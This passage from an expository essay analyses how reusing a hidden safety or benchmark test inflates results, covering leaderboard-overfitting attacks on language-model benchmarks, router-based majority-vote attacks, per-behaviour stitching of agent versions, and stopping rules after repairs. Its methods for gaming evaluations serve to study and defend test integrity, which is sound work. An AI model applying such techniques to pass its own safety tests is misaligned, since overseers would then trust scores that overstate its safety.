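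Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain is at least of order √(k/n) with probability two thirds, provided the scores are accurate to within 1/√n. That margin is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so rounding scores to whole percentages would not stop the attack. Kaggle, the competition site whose leaderboard they modelled, rounded to five decimal places. They also simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which ones. The leaderboard score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

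The Ladder was much less vulnerable to the attack. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it by keeping only the lists that set a new record, since an attacker learns nothing from the others. Each record is harder to beat than the last, so there are only about log k of them, and the false gain is at most of order √(log k/n). In the simulation, the Ladder's error was no larger than the gain the best single random list gets by chance. For 400 lists and 4,000 labels, that gain is a little over 2 points.

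An attacker with unlimited submissions can still overfit a leaderboard that uses Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an entrant who looks for features that seem useful, one at a time, by noting which one caused the last jump in the leaderboard score. The researchers shuffled the outcomes so that no feature could predict them. The entrant still collected ten features, all of which matched the leaderboard data by chance. A model that combines such features can strongly overfit that data. This doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, because its bound allows errors of many points on a small test.

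The same arithmetic applies to honest work. Ullman stresses in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this kind of overfitting does not come from malice or error, and that it occurs even when analysts correctly apply significance tests and control for multiple comparisons. A developer who makes 30 small changes to an agent's instructions, keeps the half with fewer failures and merges them has done what the attacker did. The developer's false gain may be much smaller, since many changes have a real effect and merged changes rarely add up as neatly as votes. But the test score doesn't show how much of the improvement is real.

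### What no method can promise

Noise and the Ladder defeat particular attacks, but two theorems limit how well any method of reporting results can protect against all attacks. Both theorems concern statistical queries, which are questions about what share of a population has some yes/no property, such as "On what share of scenarios would this agent fail?"

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no computationally efficient method with n samples can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of n². Methods that add noise to their answers can already handle about n² questions, so this limit is essentially tight.

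The proofs borrow a technique for catching film pirates. A company gives each customer a copy with slightly different watermarks. Pirates may mix their copies to blur the marks, but a fingerprinting code chooses the marks so that the company can still identify at least one pirate from the mixture. In the proofs, the possible data points are the customers and the n points in the sample are the pirates. The analyst knows the whole population but not which points the evaluator holds. Each question assigns every possible point a 0 or a 1, like a watermark, and the evaluator's accurate answers gradually reveal a point in the sample. The analyst then leaves that point out of later questions and looks for the next one.

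Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to recover each of nearly n points, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman recover the sample with about n² questions in total by using an interactive code. The code works like a company that cancels each pirate's subscription while a television series is still running. Once the analyst knows almost all the points, they can write a question on which the sample is badly unrepresentative.

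Hardt and Ullman's limit holds under three conditions. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, must exist. The analyst needs them to encrypt the questions, so that the evaluator can't work out an answer from their values at points outside its sample. Computer scientists widely believe that one-way functions exist, and much of cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved it. This assumption is unnecessary if the evaluator reports only quantities calculated from its own sample, as an ordinary test score is. Second, the number of possible records must grow faster than any power of n, since otherwise a large sample would reproduce the population. If each record consists of d yes/no entries, that number is 2^d. Third, the limit covers only methods that run in a reasonable time. Methods with running times exponential in d can answer far more questions, unless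 d is of the order of n². In that case, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds for any method, however much computing power it uses.

For a safety test of 300 scenarios, n² is 90,000. A developer with a dozen rounds of fixing is far below this limit, and no developer knows the population as well as the analyst in the proof. The theorems are more relevant to secrecy. Both papers prove that an efficient evaluator who keeps answering accurately beyond the limit is "blatantly non-private", meaning that the answers reveal nearly the whole sample. An organisation can therefore withhold its scenarios and still reveal them through the scores, if it answers enough well-chosen questions.

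### Many ways to be best

The Ladder avoids these limits by reporting only the best score so far, which works when everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines cases where people disagree about what "best" means.

In this setting, a benchmark scores every model on d criteria, such as different tasks or kinds of harm. A model's d scores make up its profile, and lower scores are better. Users weight the criteria differently, with weights that add up to 1. After each submission, a user requests a weighting, and the leaderboard has to estimate the lowest weighted score among all models submitted so far. With a single criterion, this is the problem the Ladder addresses.

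Allouah and Duchi give an example in which three models arrive in turn and are scored on two criteria, with lower scores being better. The models score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Under equal weights, the first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the second beats the first by 0.1. If a user cares only about the second criterion, the third model scores 0.1 and beats the second by 0.3. Each new model is the best so far under some weighting, although none is better than the others on both criteria.

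They define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of score profiles in which each profile beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, at most 11 models can take the lead in turn, since scores run from 0 to 1. If any weighting is allowed, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, even at a constant margin.

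A large capacity makes the leaderboard leak information, because it must report a score that depends on the hidden test whenever a new model takes the lead. The proof uses this leak to answer arbitrary questions about the population. The analyst takes a long sequence of profiles that can lead in turn and shifts each one slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to one question. The shift is small compared with the margin, so the model still takes the lead under its own weighting. The leaderboard must then report its score, and the analyst subtracts the known part to get the answer. A leaderboard that publishes only best scores can therefore be used to answer as many adaptive questions as the capacity allows, so Steinke and Ullman's lower bound applies to it.

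For a fixed accuracy and a small, fixed chance of error, the number n of test items needed for k submissions is

- of order log k, for any fixed number of criteria;
- of order √k, once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k.

Between these two cases, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, d, until it reaches √k. The number of criteria needed to reach the full penalty therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The theorem does not give the constant. In a simulation with 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions, Allouah and Duchi's construction needed 36 criteria to expose every chance fluctuation, three times the base-2 logarithm of 4,096. The resulting error was more than four times that of a leaderboard with one fixed weighting.

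The order-√k penalty returns even if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only an approximately best model. The analyst submits two models at a time, one whose score contains the unknown answer and one with a known score, and sees which wins. Each comparison halves the range of possible answers. Fixing the weightings before the interaction begins doesn't help either, because the lower bound still holds.

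Allouah and Duchi also give a mechanism that nearly matches the lower bound. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a set of noisy profiles and checks whether a new model beats all of them, by a margin, under at least one permitted weighting. It checks every weighting because a model that is useless under the current weights may be best under later ones. If the model passes this noisy check, the mechanism adds noise to its profile and stores it; otherwise the set doesn't change. The frontier capacity limits how often the set can grow, and so how much the mechanism reveals. The guarantee is unattainable for small tests. With 300 items and a target error of 5 percentage points, the noise prescribed in the proof has a standard deviation above 17, on scores that run from 0 to 1.

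### The attacks on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the vulnerability appears in real data by attacking archived results from four multi-task language model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided each benchmark's items into a calibration set, a reused set that served as the leaderboard, and a held-out set that represented the population.

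The attack adapts Blum and Hardt's majority vote. The attacker uses the calibration set to pick two good models with complementary strengths, then generates thousands of routers that assign each prompt to one of the two models by coin flip. No model has to run again, because the archive already contains both models' scores on every prompt. The attacker submits all the routers, keeps those that the feedback shows to be good, and builds a final router that follows their majority vote on each prompt. The final router is the only submission that depends on feedback.

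Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's overall average only when it sets a new record. With Pareto feedback, it publishes a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They ran each attack 250 times, dividing the items differently into reused and held-out sets each time. The score gap in the table is the largest difference during an attack between the best published score and the best score on the held-out items, reported as the 90th percentile over the trials, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that beats every genuine model on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

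| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

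No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Lite, the router built from Pareto feedback had an average rank of 1.02 on the reused items but 4.06 on the held-out ones. The amount of feedback accounts for much of the difference between Pareto and scalar feedback. On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard revealed scores for about 1,018 random routers under Pareto feedback and about two under scalar feedback.

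Scalar feedback was also unsafe, especially on LiveBench, which had only 204 reused items. On a test that small, the best of about 2,000 random routers can look very good by luck, even if the attacker learns only when a router sets a new record. LiveBench is closer in size to a typical safety test than the other three benchmarks are.

Requiring a clear improvement reduces the share of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, the share fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback when a router had to beat all earlier submissions by half a percentage point under some weighting. Larger margins reduced it further, but very large ones made the published scores less accurate because the leaderboard withheld real improvements.

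These are deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a team that retrains a model between tests could make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. To find out, they suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh samples. Real models may also differ in fewer ways than the theory allows, in which case few of them could take the lead in turn. But the attacks do undermine Blum and Hardt's reassuring argument that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. With several criteria, a researcher can follow that rule and still receive a great deal of feedback about the test.

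### Safety suites that report many behaviours

Safety suites often score behaviours separately because an agent that leaks passwords needs a different repair from one that deletes logs. But separate scores also let a developer accept a worse score on one behaviour for a better score on another, and call a new version the best by a standard not used for the last one.

How much this matters depends on which comparisons people make. If they compare versions on only one behaviour at a time, the frontier capacity is 1 + d × ⌊1/γ⌋, where d is the number of behaviours, γ is the margin and the brackets mean rounding down. At a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 21 for one behaviour and 241 for twelve. The capacity then grows in proportion to the number of behaviours, and Allouah and Duchi's lower bound reaches the order of √k only when there are about as many behaviours as submissions. The capacity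 grows exponentially only if people combine behaviours with arbitrary weights. The suite's designers can't prevent this if they publish a score for each behaviour, because readers can then weight the scores however they like.

After a dozen rounds of fixing, log k is about 2.5 and √k is about 3.5, so the difference between them hardly matters. The number of items per task, which is n in Allouah and Duchi's theorem, matters more. A suite of 300 scenarios divided among twelve behaviours has an n of 25, and finding no failures in the first test on 25 scenarios only rules out failure rates above about 11%.

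Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent, all equally unsafe. For every behaviour, each version has a 10% chance of failing any given scenario, independently of the other versions. If the suite reports only the total number of failures, the best version will show about 22 failures out of 300, against a true average of 30. If the suite reports each behaviour separately, the developer can build an agent that recognises the kind of request and loads the instructions from whichever version did best on that behaviour. The best version for each behaviour averages about half a failure in 25 scenarios, so the combined agent would show about 6 failures in 300, or 2%. On a fresh test of the same size, it would fail about 30 again.

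The example exaggerates the effect, because versions of one agent tend to fail the same scenarios, which leaves less chance variation to select from. Still, it requires only one adaptive step and no bad faith, and the developer uses the breakdown as its designers intended. One safeguard could be to give the developer a breakdown for practice scenarios but only a single overall result for the sealed ones. Allouah and Duchi note that such restrictions leave some users unable to make the comparison that matters to them. A hospital that cares mainly about leaked records, for example, would get no separate figure for that behaviour from the sealed test.

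## How many rounds of fixing a safety test can survive: a worked calculation

Consider again the developer who fixes an agent until it passes all 300 scenarios. The counting theorem of Dwork and colleagues puts a number on what that final clean result is worth. If the feedback could have led the developer to at most N different systems, the chance that any of them passes all n scenarios despite a population failure rate of p is at most N × (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the limit that a clean result supports:

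p = 1 − (0.05/N)^(1/n)

With N = 1 this is the exact form of the rule of three, and for 300 scenarios it gives 0.99%. N is larger when the developer could have learned more, and a larger N makes the limit looser.

Several groups have published similar counts. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, counted feedback histories for a tool that checks every new version of a model on the same hidden data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, did the same with medical software updates in mind, and Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, did it for AI agents that revise their own code and prompts. All three concern tests of whether a model is accurate enough or better than an earlier one. The limits below come from a new calculation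 that applies the same kind of count to a test that must show no failures.

### Counting the possible systems

Let R be the number of times the developer runs the test, including the last, clean run, so there are R − 1 rounds of fixing. Assume that the 300 scenarios are independent draws, that the developer runs each version on each scenario once, and that the developer sees only the feedback from the test.

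- **Pass or fail only, stopping at the first pass.** As explained earlier, the list then holds one system per run, so N = R.
- **Pass or fail only, with testing continuing after a pass.** This happens when a company ships the agent and later runs its updates on the same scenarios. Every run now has two possible outcomes, so N = 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is 2^R − 1.
- **"Fail" plus one of eight labels.** The evaluators name the kind of behaviour that went most wrong. Each failed run can lead to eight different next versions, so N = 1 + 8 + 64 + … over R terms.
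- **The number of failures.** A failed run has 300 possible counts. N is at most 301^(R−1).
- **Which scenarios failed, by number only.** There are 2^300 subsets of the scenarios, so N is at most 2^(300(R−1)).

The table gives the highest population failure rate that a clean result on run R leaves open, at 95% confidence.

| Feedback | R = 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
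| Pass/fail, stop at first pass | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Pass/fail, continue after a pass | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 21% | 90% |
| "Fail" plus one of eight labels | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 13% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Number of failures | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 17% | 31% | 85% | ~100% |
| Which scenarios failed | 1.0% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |

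If the developer reads the failed scenarios as well as their numbers, the count gives no limit at all, even after one fix.

Strictly speaking, a single fix exhausts the test at every feedback level, because the limit then stays above 1.0%. A developer therefore has to decide how much of a rise in the limit is acceptable. The next table shows how many rounds of fixing are possible with the 300 scenarios under three such choices.

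| Feedback | Limit of 2% | Limit of 3% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, stop at first pass | 20 | about 460 | about 240,000 |
| Pass/fail, continue after a pass | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| "Fail" plus one of eight labels | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Number of failures | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Which scenarios failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why "fail" gives away so little

A developer can fail a test 19 times, change the system after every failure and still end up with a limit of 2.0%. Renggli and colleagues, who found the same count for their tool, concede that this might look counter-intuitive, because a procedure that leaks information needs no more data than one that leaks nothing.

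But after a "fail", the developer only moves on to the next item of a plan that was, in effect, complete before the first run. The drawback of Renggli and colleagues' approach is that the test must be retired after the first pass, so the next version needs new scenarios. The old ones can then go to the developers as practice material.

The plan can be as clever as the developer likes. Between runs, the engineers can study practice scenarios, other tests or users' complaints, because the theorem restricts only what they learn from the sealed test. But they can easily break the theorem's conditions without noticing.

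R must be a maximum set in advance. If the developer instead continues until the agent passes and then puts the number of runs into the formula, the formula allows a 5% error on the first run, 2.5% on the second, 1.67% on the third and so on, which adds up to 18% over 20 runs. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by giving run t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) of the total error. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the testing lasts, so the developer doesn't have to set a maximum. With 300 scenarios, the limit is then 1.2% on the first run, 2.5% on the tenth and 3.0% on the twentieth.

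Another is that the message is only "fail". "Fail, but it was close" gives the developer more information, and the extra bits add up over repeated runs, as the labels in the table show. The labels may still be worth using. Knowing that the agent leaked a password helps an engineer find a fix, and after two fixes the limit is 2.4%, compared with 4.7% for a developer who sees the number of failures. If the evaluators want to report numbers, they can report "20 or more" whenever the count reaches 20. That leaves 20 possible messages instead of 300 and lowers the limit after ten runs from 17% to 9.5%.

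Submitting several versions at once also enlarges the list. With eight versions in each of 20 runs, N is 160 and the limit 2.7%.

If passes are rare, developers who keep using the test after a pass get a lower limit than the one in the second row of the table. If they allow themselves 20 runs and retire the test at the third pass, there are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 possible systems, far fewer than 2^20, and the limit is 3.3% instead of 5.5%. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses the same count for a coding agent that keeps a change only if it passes a fixed set of tasks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses it for AI agents that train models and learn only whether each model beats the best so far. With 5,000 examples and at most seven improvements in 50 attempts, the margin of error on a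 model's score is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, although about 14 million histories could have led to the seventh.

### A useless fix, repeated twenty times

The limits are upper bounds, and how close real results come to them depends on the row. With pass/fail feedback, results can come very close by luck alone.

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, at random, on any scenario. The developer makes a change that does nothing and runs the test again. Each run has a 4.9% chance of coming out clean, so the chance that at least one of 20 runs is clean is

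1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 = 63%

The developer then has a clean result and a history of repeated repairs, but the agent is as unsafe as it was at the start. This doesn't contradict the table, because after 20 runs a clean result excludes only failure rates above 2.0%. An agent with a 2% failure rate would pass at least one of the 20 runs about 4.6% of the time. A developer with no skill and no information can therefore almost exactly reach the ceiling in the first row by trying again.

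The 63% depends on the runs being independent. If the agent always fails the same scenarios, it will never pass, however many useless fixes the developer tries. Real agents fall between these two cases. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a small model's estimated failure probability was near zero with only a few samples per prompt, and settled at a higher value only after a moderate number of repeats. Many of the failures therefore don't show up in a single run. Running each scenario several times and counting any failure would make a lucky pass less likely, but would also make the test stricter.

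### Ten fresh tests or one reused test

A developer could avoid reuse by writing new scenarios for every run. To support a 1% limit on the failure rate over ten runs, each test would need 528 new scenarios. A system with a 1% failure rate passes all 528 about 0.5% of the time, so its chance of passing at least one of the ten tests is about 5%.

A developer who writes a single test of 528 scenarios and uses it ten times with pass/fail feedback can claim the same 1% limit as the developer who wrote 5,280 scenarios, because N = 10 in both calculations.

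Testing many candidates requires a correction for the number of tries even when nothing leaks, and reusing a test with pass/fail feedback requires no further correction. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same correction. It requires the developer to freeze each candidate before drawing a fresh sample to test it, and still divides the permitted error among all the candidates. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total sample size for T fresh test sets as T × ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and δ the chance of exceeding it. This is T times what a single set would need for T models fixed in advance.

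An advantage of fresh tests is that engineers can read every transcript from a failed run and train on it, since the next run uses other scenarios. If the test will be reused, they are allowed to see only the word "fail".

Reusing a test no longer saves scenarios if the developer sees the number of failures. A single reused test would need about 8,400 scenarios to support a 1% limit after ten runs, more than the 5,280 needed for ten fresh tests together. For longer sequences, and for claims about accuracy, reusing a test with pass/fail feedback still takes far fewer examples than using fresh tests, even if testing continues after a pass. Renggli and colleagues calculate that 6,279 labelled examples are enough to judge 32 successive versions to within 5 percentage points at 99.99% reliability. By their formula, 32 fresh sets would take about 81,000 in total.

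Whether such numbers are practical depends on how long each item takes to write and label. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds each. Nobody can judge in two seconds whether an agent that ran commands for ten minutes behaved safely, and writing a new scenario takes longer still. Writing 300 practice scenarios and 300 sealed ones that return only "pass" or "fail" takes less work.

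### Patching the scenarios that failed

Without a sealed set, the developer reads the failures and repairs them. As the first example, with its 12 failures, showed, patching only the failed scenarios guarantees a clean rerun but hardly changes the population failure rate. If an agent fails 3% of the population and 9 of the 300 test scenarios, and the developer adds one instruction for each of those nine, a fresh test of 300 scenarios would still have no failures only about once in 10,000 tries.

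The theorem gives no limit here because it has to cover this developer and worse ones. An agent that behaves well only on the 300 scenarios it has memorised would also pass the test.

How much a real repair achieves depends on how many causes lie behind the failures. Suppose the 3% comes from a number of equally common causes, and each repair removes the whole cause of the failure that prompted it without doing other damage. Nine failures then leave these rates on average:

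| Number of causes | Failure rate after the repairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08% |
| 9 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| Every failure has its own cause | 3.0% |

All four agents have the same test history, 9 failures followed by none, but sorting the failed transcripts by cause would show how they differ. Nine failures that fall into three groups of three suggest that few causes remain unseen, while nine with nothing in common suggest that many do. The number of causes that appeared exactly once, divided by 300, estimates the chance that a new scenario will fail from a cause the test missed. This works because a scenario removed from the test would show a cause missing from the other 299 only if it were the sole example of that cause. Nine unrelated failures give 9/300, or 3%, which is the failure rate before any repair. The estimate assumes that the engineers have identified the causes correctly and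 that the repairs work. Engineers in other fields have spent longer dealing with the question of whether a repair has cured a fault or only hidden it.

Developers can also read everything and still get a guarantee if they restrict what goes into the system. Suppose they write down 100 possible repairs before the first run, then test the agent, read every failed transcript and choose one repair from the list. However much they read, the final agent is one of 100 that were settled before anybody saw the test, so N = 100 and a clean rerun supports a limit of 2.5%. With ten optional repairs that they may combine freely, there are 1,024 possible agents and the limit is 3.3%. Bertran and colleagues apply the same principle to AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent searches for a good model using validation data, and a second agent, which never sees that data, must rebuild the model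 from a summary of a few dozen tokens (short pieces of text). The number of possible summaries bounds how far the rebuilt model can have overfitted. For the guarantee to hold in the safety test, the repairs must not come from the transcripts, which rules out training the model on its own failures.

### How cautious the other limits are

The figures for developers who see the number of failures are much further from likely outcomes than the pass/fail figures. After ten runs, the table allows for a failure rate of 17%. But if a developer tried ten versions that each had a failure rate of 5%, the chance of at least one clean run by luck alone would be about two in a million. To get near 17%, the developer would have to design versions whose failure counts reveal which scenarios the test contains, and the calculation doesn't show that nine counts would be enough. *A Data Quality-Driven View of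 MLOps* (2021), which counts pass/fail histories for a similar testing tool, gives this as the method's main limitation, since the analysis covers a developer who is deliberately trying to overfit to the hidden test.

The 50% for a single fix with known failures is also pessimistic, since it allows for every possible set of failures. One can instead divide the 5% error equally among the 301 possible numbers of failures, and then divide each share among the sets of that size, as Sun and colleagues divide theirs among histories. If the first run had 12 failures and the developer learns only which scenarios failed, the limit after the fix is 17%. With one failure, it is 4.7%. These guarantees are also valid, but developers will rarely fix an agent knowing only which scenarios it failed.

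Similarity between versions is another reason for the gap. The union bound adds up each version's chance of passing wrongly as if no two versions could pass wrongly together. But if ten successive versions behave almost identically and consistently fail on the same scenarios, they will all pass the 300-scenario test or all fail it. The chance that at least one version with a 1% failure rate passes then stays near 4.9%, compared with 39% for ten independent tries. Feng and colleagues built procedures that account for this overlap and also transfer the error allowance of a version that passes to later versions. In their empirical analyses, these procedures approved substantially more of the beneficial modifications than a plain correction for the number of possible histories, and still controlled the rate of bad approvals.

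A regulator who doesn't know the developer and has just the clean result and the number of runs can still rely only on the worst-case limit. The developer may have good reason to believe that the rate is lower, but that reason comes from knowing what the fixes were, not from the test.

### Near-duplicate scenarios

Every figure so far assumes 300 independent scenarios. If groups of them are near-duplicates written from one template, a clean first result is weaker evidence of safety, and so is a clean result after each round of fixing.

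For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the survey correction described earlier gave a ceiling of about 1.9% after a first clean run. Kaur recommends a more careful model, the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own failure rate, scattered around the population rate. When a run has no failures, this model gives a lower ceiling than the survey correction.

| Composition of the 300 scenarios | First clean run | Clean result on the tenth run, pass/fail only |
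|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 30 families of 10, correlation 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 12 families of 25, correlation 0.1 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 30 scenarios, each copied 10 times | 9.5% | 16% |

Nobody knows the correlation in advance. A clean run can't show it, because there are no failures to cluster, but an earlier run with failures can. If 9 failures fall into two families, the effective size of the test is much closer to the number of families than to 300.

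Near-duplicates also spoil tests that are supposed to be fresh. If an evaluator makes a new test by rewording the old scenarios, an agent patched for nine failures will probably pass the reworded versions of those nine too, because the same situations guided the fixes.

### Rare harms

For harms that occur in fewer than about one case in a thousand, reuse is a secondary problem, because even a clean result on first use is weak evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur, who works for the research arm of the security vendor APIsec, examined eight test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The calculation uses only each suite's size and assumed failure rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The arithmetic is easy to verify independently.

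If a harm occurs in 1% of cases, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance that an unsafe model passes below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the harm occurs in 0.1% of cases, an unsafe model passes the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, the 520 of AdvBench 59% of the time and the 2,100 of the largest suite 12% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes even the largest suite 81% of the time.

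When harms are this rare, a useless fix is likely to pass the test within a few runs. If failures are random, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 93% chance of at least one clean run in three runs of 520 prompts. Even a clean first run should barely change one's beliefs about the harm rate. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, a halving of the kind safety reports often claim. Someone who initially thinks the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean run of 520 prompts.

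The evidence needed to release a system depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who treats releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the system is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. To justify release, the regulator needs 915 prompts in a row without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A developer who has just seen an earlier version fail should start from worse than even odds. At four to one odds in favor of the higher rate, the requirement for 0.1% rises from 9,204 prompts to about 12,000.

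Rounds of fixing add to the number of scenarios a test needs. To exclude a harm rate of 0.1% after ten runs with pass/fail feedback, a reused test needs about 5,300 independent scenarios. Ten fresh tests would need 53,000 in total, and a reused test that shows the number of failures would need about 107,000. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a generous upper limit for any benchmark. At that size, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher of the two rates by less than half if that rate is below roughly 14 in a million.

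A more promising way to test for rare failures is to make them common. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on software that runs many processes at once, describes a bug that appears in 1% of test runs. A programmer needs 458 runs without a failure to be 99% sure that a fix has worked. If a new test triggers the bug 30% of the time, 13 runs are enough. For an AI agent, this would mean writing scenarios around the known weakness, such as emails that contain instructions, instead of sampling ordinary tasks. A clean result limits the failure rate only in those situations, so testers still have to estimate how often the situations arise in use.

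Kaur makes a similar case for skilled red teaming. Suppose a campaign would elicit harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that finds nothing provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The two percentages are illustrative. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the tester tries, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To learn the 90% figure, testers would have to run the campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result.

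## Retesting after a repair in safety-critical software and medical devices

Nuclear engineers and medical-device regulators have also had to decide how much evidence a passed test provides when an earlier version of the system failed one. The nuclear case is simpler because the engineers could generate new test cases for every test and never had to reuse any. They only had to work out the effects of the failure and the repair.

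### How much more testing a failure calls for

The problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) comes from the protection software of a nuclear reactor. A "demand" is a set of sensor readings that require the software to shut the reactor down safely. The design allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, a modest target because a simpler system without software served as a backup. All sides accepted that the utility's simulator could generate demands as they would occur in operation and that testers could judge each outcome correctly. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 4,603 demands in a row without a failure support that target at 99% confidence.

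A regulator won't license software with a known fault, so if the software fails during the test, the engineers must find the fault and remove it. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This is strict in that the software gets no credit for the demands it handled before the failure, but with enough repeats it will eventually pass by luck even if the engineers repair nothing. An early failure also suggests that the developers work carelessly or that the system is too complex, and removing one fault fixes neither problem.

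Littlewood and Wright therefore carry the bad news forward. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After r failures in n demands, the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to

p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

The software passes when the probability that p, its probability of failure per demand, is below 0.001 reaches 99%. With no failures this takes 4,602 demands. With one failure it takes 6,635 in total, regardless of when the failure happened. If the software fails on demand 1,000, it must handle 5,635 demands without a failure after the repair, about 1,000 more than in the original test. Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033.

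After a later failure, the next test is shorter than the original. Software that fails on the very last demand needs only 2,033 more, which Littlewood and Wright consider wrong for a safety-critical system. They trace the problem to the way the target is worded. Being 99% sure that p is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the target doesn't limit how much higher. They prefer to ask how likely the software is to get through its next m demands without a failure. After n demands with no failures, that probability is

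(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For n = 4,602, the probability of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands but only 82% over the next 1,000. Under a target of this form with m above 1, every failure, however late, makes the next test longer than the one before. The table gives the total number of demands the software must have faced, including the failed ones, for three targets that all start at 4,602.

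| Failures so far | 99% sure that p is below 0.001 | 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands | 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 | 50,372 |

Littlewood and Wright derive similar rules for systems that run continuously, using running time instead of demands. Only the totals matter, so testers can run the demands in batches, one kind of accident at a time, as long as they finish the whole test before applying the rule. Many AI safety suites group their scenarios in the same way.

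Under these rules, the developer whose agent failed 12 of 300 scenarios would need about 1,640 new scenarios without a failure, or 1,940 in total, to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, starting from the same uniform prior. For a 95% chance of getting through the next 15 scenarios, the agent would need about 3,500 new ones without a failure. Passing 300 new scenarios would fall far short of both targets.

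These rules assume that p is the same before and after the repair, although the engineers have removed a fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that some faults cause failures orders of magnitude more often than others, so removing one may barely reduce p. But they concede that the rules aren't cautious enough about bad repairs, which can introduce a new fault and make p much higher. They suggest modelling the repair itself, but leave this aside as difficult.

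### Curing a fault or hiding it

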